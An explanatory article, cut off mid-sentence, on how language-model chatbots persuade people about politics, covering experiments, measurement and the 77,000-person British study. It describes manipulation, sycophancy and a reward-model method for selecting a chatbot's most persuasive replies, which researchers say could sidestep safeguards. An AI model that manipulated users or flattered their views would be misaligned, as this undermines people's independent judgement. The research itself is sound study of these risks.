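# Political persuasion by language models, and how well the models resist manipulation

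## Persuasion, manipulation and how they are measured

Political persuasion by language models is the use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to change what people think about a policy or a candidate. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers pay people to talk with a chatbot and ask for their opinion before and after. The subject also includes how users change the positions chatbots express. A user who disagrees with a chatbot, or gives it a misleading argument, may get it to retract what it just said.

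A language model is a program that has learned, from an enormous quantity of text, to continue a passage one small piece at a time, so when given a question, it continues with an answer. Its training text includes speeches, newspaper columns and forum arguments from every side of most political disputes, so it can usually argue for or against a policy. Which side a user gets depends on two later steps. Developers first put the model through post-training, further training that shapes how it behaves in conversation, such as what it refuses to do and how readily it offers an opinion. Then whoever deploys it as a chatbot writes a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that the user usually never sees.

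A short instruction is enough to set which side a chatbot argues. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for Kamala Harris with some American participants and for Donald Trump with others. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) instructed theirs to argue against each participant's existing view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone.

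### Persuasion and manipulation

Many AI researchers use the definitions in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). They define persuasion as influence that shapes a person's belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist, which excludes threats and force. Persuasion can be rational or manipulative. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits predictable errors of judgement, or misrepresents information, in a way likely to damage the person's ability to decide.

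Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" more narrowly, for the rational kind only. The broader usage suits experiments better because a person or an AI system told to change someone's opinion is likely to mix rational and non-rational means, as *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out.

A hypothetical case shows how hard it is to separate persuasion from manipulation. A town is about to vote on closing its high street to cars. A chatbot instructed to win support for the closure truthfully tells a resident that after similar closures in two nearby towns, air pollution fell, shop takings rose, and ambulances were no slower. It leaves out a third town, where takings collapsed and the council reopened the road. This looks like rational persuasion because the resident has received relevant facts that she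 can check, but she has also come away with a false picture of what usually happens.

Philosophers disagree about whether a case like this is manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most theories of manipulation into three groups. Some define it as influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden. On that view, it matters a great deal whether the resident knows about the chatbot's instructions, and the same sentences might be acceptable from a bot with a campaign's name on it but manipulative from a general assistant. Other theories define manipulation as trickery, meaning an attempt to give someone a faulty belief, emotion or reason, and under these the missing third town counts heavily. Under theories that define it as pressure short of coercion, such as nagging or emotional blackmail, nothing in the conversation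 would be manipulative. The encyclopedia entry does allow that someone might manipulate with accurate information by selecting what to present. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter reviewing the debate, raises the suspicion that no definition will ever capture manipulation.

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how far people's beliefs and behaviour moved. They treat the use of these cues as a harm in itself because it shows no respect for the person's reasoning. The frequency of the cues did not consistently predict how far people moved. The researchers called the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a shift in someone's answer could come from good reasons as easily as from bad ones. The same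 caution applies to nearly every number in this field. A test without human participants can detect attempts at manipulation but can't show whether they change anyone's mind.

### Logos, pathos and ethos

Aristotle held that a speech persuades through the argument itself (logos), the hearer's emotional state (pathos) or the speaker's character (ethos). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on *Aristotle's Rhetoric*, speakers must earn credibility in the speech itself by showing good sense, virtue and goodwill, whatever their prior reputation. A chatbot also builds ethos when it opens a reply by saying that the user's worry is reasonable and that the evidence is mixed, before it has argued anything.

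The categories overlap. Aristotle defined anger as a response to an undeserved slight, so a speaker can make an audience angry by convincing it that a slight took place. "The water company raised its prices the week after the flood" is a factual claim that anyone can check, but its purpose in a speech is probably to cause anger. Appeals to emotion are also not always manipulative. Few people would call graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body manipulative just because they provoke emotion.

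Logos causes the most confusion, because readers tend to conflate sounding logical, citing evidence and being right. In the high street example, "Without cars people will linger, and people who linger spend more, so the shops will gain" has premises and a conclusion but no evidence. "A survey last year found takings up 18%" cites evidence, but the survey may not exist. A resident who says only that the street would be nicer has given hardly any argument but could still be correct. Aristotle drew part of this distinction when he wrote of arguments that persuade by proving and arguments that persuade by only seeming to prove.

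Each of these properties needs its own measurement. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made in a conversation, and separately rated the accuracy of each claim. Conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive, but information density counts true and false claims equally.

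### Calculating a persuasion effect

Hackenburg and colleagues define the persuasion effect as the average opinion, after the conversation, of the people the chatbot tried to persuade, minus the average opinion of a control group it did not try to persuade. Suppose eight residents rate their agreement with "The council should close the high street to cars" from 0 to 100. Four then talk with a chatbot that argues for the closure, and four with one that talks about gardening. The persuasion effect is the first group's average rating after the conversation minus the gardening group's average.

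| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for the closure | 20, 40, 48, 72 (average 45) | 34, 49, 57, 80 (average 55) |
| Chatbot talked about gardening | 22, 38, 46, 74 (average 45) | 24, 40, 49, 75 (average 47) |

The persuasion effect is 55 − 47 = 8 percentage points on the scale. The first group rose by 10, but the gardening group also rose by 2 even though nobody tried to persuade them, perhaps because they thought the question over between the two answers. The first group would presumably have risen by 2 without persuasion as well, so those 2 points are subtracted.

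The subtraction only works if the two groups were similar at the start. If residents could choose their chatbot, those interested in politics might pick the political one, and the comparison would mix the effect of the conversation with existing differences between the groups. To prevent this, a computer assigns people at random. With eight people, chance could easily produce unequal groups (the starting averages in the table are equal by design), but with thousands the differences mostly even out, and researchers adjust for each person's earlier answer to remove much of what is left. People who drop out after the assignment can upset the balance again. Hackenburg and colleagues lost between about 2% and 4% of participants this way, and their main results held when they assumed that the missing people had not changed their minds.

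The measured effect also depends on what the control group does. In many experiments, the control group chats about something harmless, such as impressions of autumn in the study by Velez and colleagues. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that leaned towards one side, so their study measures what a conversation adds to reading slanted material. The same chatbot would probably score lower when compared with the cards than with a harmless chat.

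Every estimate is uncertain, and researchers usually report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range produced by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the experiment. Velez and colleagues tested two ways a chatbot might persuade people about basic income. In stealth persuasion, the chatbot slipped arguments into eight weeks of conversations on other topics. In overt persuasion, a single conversation was openly devoted to the case. The stealth arguments shifted support on a yes-or-no measure by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. That range includes zero, so on this measure the data are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect of 3 points, which could decide a close election. The overt conversation shifted support by 21 points, with an interval from 16.9 to 24.9, so chance is not a plausible explanation. This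 estimate does not account for how rarely such conversations happen in daily use.

Studies also use different scales, so researchers often compare effects by dividing each one by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely opinions are spread. The overt conversation moved people 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The standard deviation of opinions was roughly 1.4 points, so the effect was 0.36 standard deviations.

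### Points on a scale and votes

A chatbot changes a vote only if it moves someone across the threshold between no and yes, so the number of votes it changes depends on how many people are close to that threshold. An effect of 5 points on an agreement scale therefore does not mean that 5% of voters switch sides. If each of the eight residents votes for the closure when their answer is above 50, the yes votes among the four who heard the argument go from one to two, while the gardening group stays at one. The effect of 8 points on the scale becomes a difference of 25 percentage points in the vote. If the final answers of the four who heard the argument were instead 42, 49, 49 and 80, the average would still be 55 and the effect still 8 points, but no votes would have changed.

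The basic income experiment shows the same gap with real people. Scores moved by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, about an eighth of its length, but hypothetical votes changed by 21 percentage points. This is partly because Velez and colleagues counted neutral answers as votes against, so a single step between "neutral" and "support" switched a vote from one side to the other. They also took the votes from one question and the scale score from an average of three.

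Comparisons between chatbots and older campaign methods easily go wrong when their effects are measured in different units. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. In the large British experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, chatbots moved opinion by around 10 points on a 0 to 100 scale, which Simon likens to going from mildly opposed to lukewarm. Dividing one of these figures by the other gives a meaningless ratio.

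Lin and colleagues asked people separately how they rated the candidates, how likely they were to vote and whom they would vote for that day. The typical American in their sample had already put their chance of voting at 100%, so a chatbot could not raise it.

Opinions may not be a good guide to what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask people to sign real petitions. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, those that changed attitudes most did not collect the most signatures, and the correlation between attitude change and signatures was 0.05. Fifteen cases are too few to rule out a modest link, but points on an attitude scale do not translate into actions at a fixed rate.

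### Stance and sycophancy

A model that argues for basic income in one conversation and against it in the next has no obvious single opinion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* notes that definitions based on belief and intent are difficult to apply to AI systems. The term "stance" refers to the position a model expresses on a question, without assuming that the model believes anything.

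Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answer towards what the user seems to think or want. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the idea from a 2021 discussion by Cotra, who worried about AI systems that please people in the short term regardless of later consequences, to a now-popular definition by Sharma and colleagues. Under that definition, a sycophantic model gives answers that match the user's beliefs rather than true ones. This is hard to apply to many political questions, which have no agreed true answer. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) offers a definition that does not require an error. The user must give some cue about a belief or preference, the response must move towards it, and the movement must involve some loss of independent judgement or proper correction, so warmth and honest agreement don't count.

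Receptiveness is easy to confuse with sycophancy in practice. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model would be sycophantic if it bluntly said it liked the poem too, but not if it said it understood the appeal and still called the poem flawed. Yet several existing sycophancy tests score tone. The researchers had a model rewrite replies to people asking whether they had behaved badly, so that the replies engaged more thoughtfully with the asker's side. The sycophancy scores rose, even though the verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases.

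Tests of shifting judgement avoid this by varying what the user says and checking whether the model's answer changes. Some ask a model the same question twice, changing only the political views that the user mentions. Others get the model to take a position and then challenge it, to see whether the model keeps to it. Dropping a position after a good counterargument is reasonable, so the tests have to account for the quality of the argument.

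### The kinds of evidence

- Analysis of the text shows how a model argues, for instance how often it cites evidence or appeals to fear, but not whether anyone is convinced.
- Survey experiments can show that a conversation caused a change of opinion, among people whom researchers paid to have it.
- Contests with human persuaders show whether a chatbot does better than a person under the same rules, and the answer depends on who the people are and what they stand to gain.
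- Tests of the models themselves show how far a stance moves when the user's politics or arguments change.
- A field experiment shows how much persuasion is left when people use a chatbot for weeks and mostly choose their own topics.
- The record of deployed systems shows what companies and campaigns have really done with chatbots, though without a control group it can't show what that did to anyone's opinion.

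## Do chatbots argue from reasons or from feeling? Evidence from the text

Unless instructed otherwise, chatbots tend to write political arguments with plenty of reasons and little anger. The pattern goes back at least to the models of 2022. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans, run in November and December 2022 with GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. Participants read one short message in favour of a policy, such as a public smoking ban or an assault weapons ban, written by either a model or an ordinary member of the public. A control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

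On a 0 to 100 scale, the models' messages raised support for the smoking ban by 3.6 points, and the human messages raised it by 3.4. For the assault weapons ban, the increases were 1.8 points for the models and 2.4 for the humans. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. In a third experiment, which covered four other policies and had no human messages, the effect was about 3 points. The human writers were laypeople, so professional campaigners might have done better.

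The two sets of messages persuaded about equally well but left different impressions of their authors. People who read a model's message rated its author as better informed (by 3.62 points), more logical (3.47), less angry (7.25) and less inclined to tell stories (9.44) than people who read a human's message did. Ratings of warmth were about the same. The gaps were largest for anger and storytelling, so the models' messages stood out more for avoiding these than for being especially logical. In the second experiment, 94% of those who read a model's message thought a human had written it.

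Bai and colleagues also ran the messages through software that counts words by category. The models' messages scored 83 for analytic language, compared with 59 for the humans'. The models almost never wrote "I" but used "we" more often than people did. There was no reliable difference in overall emotional tone, but that score balances positive words against negative ones, so an unemotional text can score the same as one that mixes praise with anger.

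Newer models argue in much the same way even when nobody has asked them to persuade. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated 6,000 conversations between five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and artificial users who wanted information or advice. The opening questions came from four Reddit forums, so the researchers could compare the models' replies with popular human comments on the same posts. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' turns overall and 75.9% on politics, compared with 22.6% of the human comments. The human comments appealed to negative emotion about 10 percentage points more often and relied more on the testimony of non-experts.

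These figures probably overstate the contrast. The researchers used a model to label the text, after checking it against human annotators, and it found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of 7,657 model turns. With labels that broad, almost any advice that comes with a reason counts as persuasion. Many Reddit comments also weren't written to persuade, since only 63% contained any technique. Among those that did, about 36% used a logical appeal, which is still roughly half the models' rate.

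### Sounding logical and reasoning well

Labels like these don't measure the quality of the reasoning. Wu, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate*, did try to judge it, and college students came out ahead of GPT-4o. American college debaters prepare "evidence cards". They take a published text, underline its key points, highlight the words they will read aloud and write a short headline for the argument. The researchers took 30 student cards on a single debate topic, gave GPT-4o the same source texts and asked it to make its own cards. (The paper also calls the model GPT-4-turbo in places.)

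They then scored each card from 0 to 2 on ethos, pathos and logos. A top score for ethos required a peer-reviewed source, and one for pathos required vivid imagery or emotionally charged language. For logos, the headline and summary had to be precise, free of fallacies and fully in line with the side the card was meant to support. The students scored significantly higher on logos, and the two did not differ on ethos or pathos. The coders also noted which kinds of reasoning appeared on each card:

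| Share of cards containing | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-and-effect reasoning | 97% | 37% |
| Widely accepted facts | 20% | 47% |
| Statistics | 17% | 17% |
| Warnings of danger | 37% | 40% |

The ties on ethos and pathos mean little, because both sides were cutting down the same articles and so had the same credentials and emotional material to choose from. The gap in logos is more interesting, but it may be partly due to length. GPT-4o picked out about 24 words per card to read aloud and the students about 67, and it is hard to fit a cause and its effect into 24 words. The study used thirty cards on one topic and an older model, so it is weak evidence about how well current models reason. It is more useful for showing that supplying facts and connecting them are separate skills.

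Some of the features that make a model's text look reasoned are only stylistic. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) compared model-written texts with human ones and found that the models used far more phrases that display care about evidence. The models also grouped things in threes about twice as often as human experts did (7.1 times per document against 3.7) and asked fewer than half as many rhetorical questions.

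### One argument in two versions

Suppose a council is deciding whether to lower the speed limit on Mill Road, and a resident asks a chatbot for a short case in favour. It might lead with reasons:

> After the council cut the limit on Station Road to 20 mph, injuries there fell from 12 a year to 6, a reduction of 60%. The lower limit therefore prevents injuries, and Mill Road should have it too.

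Or it might lead with emotion:

> Since the speed limit on Station Road dropped to 20 mph, six families a year have been spared the call from the hospital. Parents on Mill Road still dread that call every afternoon. Their children deserve the same protection.

The first version would score well on any count of facts, statistics or logical connectives, but its percentage is wrong, because a fall from 12 to 6 is 50%. The word "therefore" is a worse problem. Injuries fell after the change, but the council may have chosen Station Road because it had just had an unusually bad year. If six injuries is normal there, the number would probably have dropped without a new limit. A comparison with similar roads that stayed at 30 mph would help to settle this, but the argument doesn't include one.

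The second version contains the same fallacy, because the word "spared" presupposes that the lower limit prevented the injuries. It has no false percentage, but it also omits the before-and-after figures, which gave the reader the easiest way to see how thin the evidence is.

In *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025) tested whether emotional wording makes fallacies harder for readers to identify. They had four models write 800 emotional versions of 200 short fallacious arguments written by people, mostly textbook examples. The new versions were meant to keep the original fallacy. Readers then tried to name the fallacy in each argument. Their score, on a measure where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.56 on the originals to about 0.48 on the rewrites, a relative drop of 14.5%. For most of the models, scores fell most when the model swapped neutral words for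 loaded ones inside the original sentence, rather than adding a story or an image.

The emotional versions were only slightly more convincing, by an average of 0.04 standard deviations. Readers found nearly all the arguments weak, rating them 1.67 out of 5 on average, so there was little persuasive force for emotion to amplify. Readers were also shown no sound arguments, so it is unclear whether emotion made them worse at telling good reasoning from bad or only less ready to point out faults.

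### How much emotion the text carries

Revision by a language model can make an essay both more emotional and more analytic. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 that argued for or against self-driving cars, using an expert's feedback. When asked for general revisions, the models used words with positive associations 37% to 54% more often and words with negative associations 24% to 38% more often. When the students revised their own essays, most such changes were under 5%. The models' versions also scored higher on analytic language and used far fewer pronouns.

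Counting emotional words is a crude way to measure pathos, though. One student wrote of a woman's death "at the hands of a self-driving Uber", which GPT-5-mini changed to "the fatal Arizona collision involving an autonomous Uber". The new phrase still has a grim word but no longer mentions the woman, and most readers would probably feel less. Part of the measured rise in emotional words may also be a side effect of grammar, because a text with fewer pronouns and more adjectives has more room for words that a dictionary links to emotion.

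How emotional a model's writing is also depends on the kind of text. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey, reports that model-written text is generally more neutral than human text. In one study it covers, model-written news articles expressed less fear and anger than human ones, but in another, model-written hotel reviews were more emotional than real guests' reviews. The even tone of a model's political answers may therefore come as much from how it has learned such answers should sound as from any general lack of feeling in its prose.

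Poungpeth and colleagues cite earlier work by Carrasco-Farre (2024), which found that models engage more deeply with moral language than people do. An argument can be calm and still appeal to fairness or duty throughout. Readers may not notice these appeals. In the experiments by Bai and colleagues, they rated whoever wrote the models' text as no more moral than whoever wrote the human text.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues, 2026) analyses millions of comments posted in Reddit's largest political forum before and after the release of ChatGPT. Toxicity and hostility fell after the release, but the researchers found no notable link between how emotional a comment was and signs that a model had helped write it. They could only guess which comments had such help, from clues such as length and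 how predictable the wording was. Still, their results suggest that civility and emotion should be measured separately, since a polite comment can be full of worry or hope.

### Answering attacks on character

In *Benchmarking Argumentative Behaviour of LLMs*, Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak (2026) collected 97 exchanges from American presidential debates in which one candidate attacked another's character and the other replied. They gave five models the same attacks and sorted the candidates' and models' replies into three types. If Donald Trump says that Hillary Clinton lacks the stamina to be president, she can rebut the charge by describing how much she travelled in office. She can undercut it by arguing that stamina has no bearing on the question, or counterattack by calling him a corrupt liar, which doesn't answer the charge but damages his credibility as a critic.

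| | Rebuttal | Undercutter | Counterattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real candidates | 59% | 9% | 32% |
| Models as generic debaters | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Models playing the candidate | 76% | 7% | 17% |

The models counterattacked about half as often as the candidates, and giving them the candidate's biography and telling them to play the part hardly changed the rate. Gajewska and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which discourages models from insulting people. That is plausible, but they tested no model without it. The rate also varied widely between models. As a generic debater, GPT-4.1 mini counterattacked 3% of the time and Gemini 3.0 Pro 24%, not far below the human rate. The models' counterattacks were often abusive. For example, Grok, playing Trump, mocked a former Miss Universe for gaining weight.

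### A default that instructions can change

Comparing a model before and after post-training is the most direct way to find out where the even tone comes from. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared the two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 84 unfinished sentences, many of them political. Given "Medicare for All would", the model without post-training continued "be a disaster for the American people", while the post-trained version described the policy neutrally. On other prompts the model without post-training leaned left, and it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. On a non-political prompt about cooking a steak, both versions gave much the same advice.

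In earlier work, Tam found a pattern in the post-trained model's internal activity that separates Republican from Democratic text, and showed that artificially strengthening it made the output more partisan. Tam therefore concludes that post-training left the model's knowledge of partisan argument in place and only stopped it from shaping ordinary answers. The evidence comes from one small model, but the conclusion is consistent with how easily campaigners and researchers get chatbots to take sides.

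A model's default even tone can persist when only the user's mood pushes against it. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025) found that the emotional tone of a prompt changed GPT-4's answers to everyday questions, but that its answers on polarising subjects such as drugs and justice stayed neutral. Post-training does not always make a model calmer. *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), a study of non-political tasks, found that post-training increased frustration in Google's Gemma but reduced it in the Qwen and OLMo model families. An even political tone is therefore better understood as something developers train for than as a natural property of language models.

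A direct instruction changes a model's style, but the effect depends on the kind of persuasion requested. When Poungpeth and colleagues told models to be as persuasive as possible, logical appeals rose to 77.4%, selective framing increased by 18 percentage points, and encouragement to reflect almost disappeared. So a model left to choose its own method mostly does more of what it already did, and gives the user less room to think. Models also become more emotional when told to. *Mind What You Ask For* (2025) found that models told to persuade rationally used clearly different language from models told to persuade emotionally. In a preliminary test by Chen and colleagues, models made arguments more emotional in 94% of cases, but they had much less control over which emotion came across. Human judges disagreed with the intended emotion 74% of the time.

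### Whether the style does the persuading

If models can add or remove emotion on request, researchers can use them to test whether emotion makes an argument more convincing. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) took 250 pairs of arguments in English and German. Both arguments in a pair supported the same side, but only one was emotional. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument to be less emotional and the other to be more emotional while keeping their content, and readers chose the more convincing argument in each combination.

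In 54% to 62% of cases, depending on the source of the arguments, the change in emotion did not affect which one readers preferred. In British and German parliamentary debates, extra emotion helped more often than it hurt, by an average of 8 percentage points. In a German collection on subjects such as health, law and finance, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, perhaps because readers expected facts. Readers judged only which text was more convincing, and a reader can find an argument convincing without changing their mind.

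Studies that do measure opinion change have mostly looked for correlations with style. Bai and colleagues found that the models' persuasiveness was correlated with readers' impressions that the author was logical, used evidence and wasn't angry. But readers may call an author logical because the message persuaded them, and the researchers advise caution about cause and effect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found no significant effect of emotional content on persuasion. Its models wrote longer and more complex messages than the people did, with less hedging, so it is hard to tell which of these differences mattered.

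*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) examined appeals to logic (logos), emotion (pathos) and credibility (ethos) in a group of 32 people and in 750 cases from an earlier debate experiment. Neither logos nor pathos had a clear association with opinion change in either group. More ethos was associated with less persuasion in both, but this could be because persuaders turn to credentials when their arguments are failing. To test whether ethos itself reduces persuasion, researchers need to randomly assign the style each person encounters, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with eight prompts that ranged from storytelling to presenting as much evidence as possible.

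## The 77,000-person experiment on what makes a chatbot persuasive

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in Britain to find out what makes a chatbot persuasive. *Science* published the results in December 2025. The experiments had 76,977 participants, but that total counts some people more than once, because the participants came from 42,357 accounts at Prolific, a company that recruits people for paid online research. Between them, they talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier (the most advanced were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and an early version of Grok-3), so they are well behind the ones people use now.

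Each participant received a random issue, such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public, or whether Britain should reach net zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. Participants answered three questions about the policy on a 0 to 100 scale and explained their views in writing. The researchers averaged the three answers. A model then argued for a position the researchers had chosen in advance. They told it not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, although the consent form mentioned that the study might involve talking to an AI. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. Most of the control group chatted with a model about a harmless subject, such as cats, printed books or iPhones. Afterwards everyone answered the three questions again.

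In the larger set of 697 issues, about 49% of the positions leaned towards Labour and 31% towards the Conservatives, although the researchers describe the issues as politically balanced. This imbalance should matter little when comparing strategies or models that all argued for the same mix. The participants were not a representative sample of the British public, but weighting the analysis of model size by age, sex and education to match the census hardly changed the results.

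### Facts against psychological technique

In each persuasive conversation, the model received one of eight prompts, again at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as it could. The other seven drew on research into political persuasion:

| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | Effect compared with the basic prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | New facts, studies and expert opinion | +2.29 |
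| Mixed | Any of the other strategies, as the model saw fit | +1.37 |
| Debate | Many kinds of argument, with rebuttals | +1.26 |
| Social norms | Signs that similar or respected people agree | +0.04 |
| Storytelling | A personal story with emotional detail | −0.02 |
| Moral reframing | Links between the policy and the person's own values | −0.78 |
| Deep canvassing | Questions and listening first, arguments later | −1.53 |

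The models moved opinion by 8.34 percentage points on the scale with the basic prompt and by 10.60, or 27% more, with the information prompt. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did worse than giving the model no strategy. Because the prompts were assigned at random, they must have caused these differences.

The ranking fits better with the view that new information moves most people a little in its own direction, whatever they believed before, than with theories of politically motivated reasoning. Those theories predict that appeals to people's identities and values persuade better than facts. But the choice of strategy accounts for only part of the total effect, since even deep canvassing, the weakest strategy, moved people by roughly 7 points. In the first set of conversations, where many of the models were small, the debate prompt did slightly better than the information prompt, though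 that gap could be due to chance.

The ranking also doesn't show that logical arguments are generally more persuasive than emotional ones. The information prompt told the model to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotion, but also to cite experts and sound authoritative, which relies on credibility as much as logic. The debate prompt offered appeals to national greatness and populism alongside cost-benefit analysis, and it still beat the basic prompt.

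The psychological techniques may also suit people better than chatbots. The storytelling prompt asked for authentic personal experience, which a chatbot doesn't have, so the model had to describe someone it had supposedly just spoken to online. Human canvassers have used deep canvassing on voters' doorsteps, and voters may value being listened to by a person more than by a chatbot. A model that spends several of its seven turns asking questions also has few left for arguing. Hackenburg and colleagues say only that these techniques worked less well for these models.

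The models seem to have followed their prompts. GPT-4o graded 1,000 conversations, and each strategy scored highest where the prompt had asked for it, though no human checked the grades. The advantage of the information prompt may not carry over to every newer model, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that the effect of prompting was uneven.

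### Picking the most persuasive reply

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. The method that worked best used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies by how persuasive they are likely to be. To build it, they took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment and cut each one off after the first turn, after the second, and so on. They then trained a version of GPT-4o to predict from each fragment how persuasive the whole conversation was. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and how they would rate the conversation, which made it less likely to memorise the examples.

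Suppose a resident tells a chatbot that closing the high street to cars would stop her mother getting to the chemist. The system would respond like this:

1. The chatbot writes 12 different replies (20 in the third experiment). One might sympathise, while another describes exemptions for disabled drivers.
2. The reward model reads the conversation with each reply added and predicts how far the resident will move, say 4 points after the sympathetic reply and 7 after the one about exemptions.
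3. The system sends the reply with the highest score, and the resident never sees the other 11.
4. She answers, and the chatbot writes another 12.

This raised the persuasion effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from 5.9 to 9.0 percentage points. That is about the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which had an effect of 8.6 points in the same experiment. The effect of the much larger Llama 3.1 405B rose from 7.6 to 9.8 points. The researchers also trained both Llama models to imitate about 9,000 earlier conversations, chosen because the participants' views had moved further than their backgrounds and starting views would predict. This made no reliable difference (the average gain was 0.26 points).

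In the University of Oxford press release *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that fine-tuning can make even tiny, easily available models as persuasive as huge proprietary systems, which means anyone could do this cheaply. But fine-tuning the small model itself, by imitation, only raised its persuasiveness from 5.9 to 6.7 points. Most of the gain came from choosing among its replies, and a version of GPT-4o did the choosing live in every conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that such methods could let people get around the safeguards on the largest proprietary models, but the system they tested still depended on one of those models. A small reward model might work just as well, but they did not test one.

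Reward modelling helped much less with models that companies had already post-trained, adding 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models' 12 candidate replies were too similar for picking the best one to help much. They also think their method could be improved, because the reward model chose only among replies written under the same strategy and so could not, for instance, choose a story over a statistic.

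### Model size, personal data and conversation

Persuasiveness rose with scale, measured by the computation used in a model's initial training. The effect grew by 1.59 points for every tenfold increase (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The cleanest evidence comes from open models that the researchers had post-trained in the same way, the smallest of which moved opinion by 1.2 points and the largest by 8.7. Models that companies had post-trained in their own ways showed no reliable trend (0.32 points, interval −1.18 to 1.85).

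Among the best models, post-training seemed to matter more than scale. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Extending the trend line suggests that using 100 times the computation of the best models in the study would add only 3.2 points. This comparison assumes that the two versions of GPT-4o differ only in their post-training, which outsiders can't check. The sizes of closed models are also guesses, and the main paper and its supplement give estimates of GPT-4o's training computation that differ by a factor of four.

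Personalisation made little difference. In about half of the conversations, the system received information about the participant, at first their initial rating and written reasons, and in later experiments also details such as age, education, party and trust in AI. This information increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (0.22 to 0.64), and by less than 1 point under every method tested.

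That is reassuring for anyone worried about chatbots with access to personal data, but the experiment didn't test every kind of targeting. A chatbot without that data can still adapt to what the person types, so the comparison shows only what the extra information adds. The researchers also assigned issues at random, whereas a campaign could use personal data to decide whom to approach about which issue.

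Conversing with a model was more persuasive than reading a message of about 200 words from it. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more. Some of this advantage may come from the back-and-forth, but a nine-minute conversation can also include much more material than a 200-word message, and the experiments did not separate the two effects.

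A month later, the researchers asked participants from the first experiment for their opinions again. The effect had fallen from 8.8 points to 3.2 (36% of the original) in one set of conversations with GPT-4o, and from 9.0 to 3.8 (42%) in another. People who had only read the message still showed an effect of 3.0 points, so the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared. The one-month estimates are fairly imprecise, and there could still be a gap of a point or two in either direction, but the results don't justify treating the extra persuasion from a conversation as permanent.

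### What one more claim is worth

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that information density, the number of claims a chatbot makes, explains much of why some chatbots were more persuasive. Across strategies, the average number of claims had a correlation of 0.77 with people's average opinion afterwards (0.76 in the preprint), and each extra claim went with an increase of 0.30 points (0.23 to 0.38). In a separate analysis across all combinations of model, training and prompt, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

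Suppose one chatbot makes 5 claims in favour of closing the high street and another makes 15. With a slope of 0.30 points per claim, the second should move residents 10 × 0.30 = 3 points further. If the first moves them 8 points, the second should move them 11.

The same calculation works for the real prompts. In the third experiment, the basic prompt produced 4.3 claims per conversation and the information prompt 21.8, so the slope predicts a gain of about 17.5 × 0.30 = 5.2 points. The actual gain was 2.8. Here are the predictions for all seven strategies:

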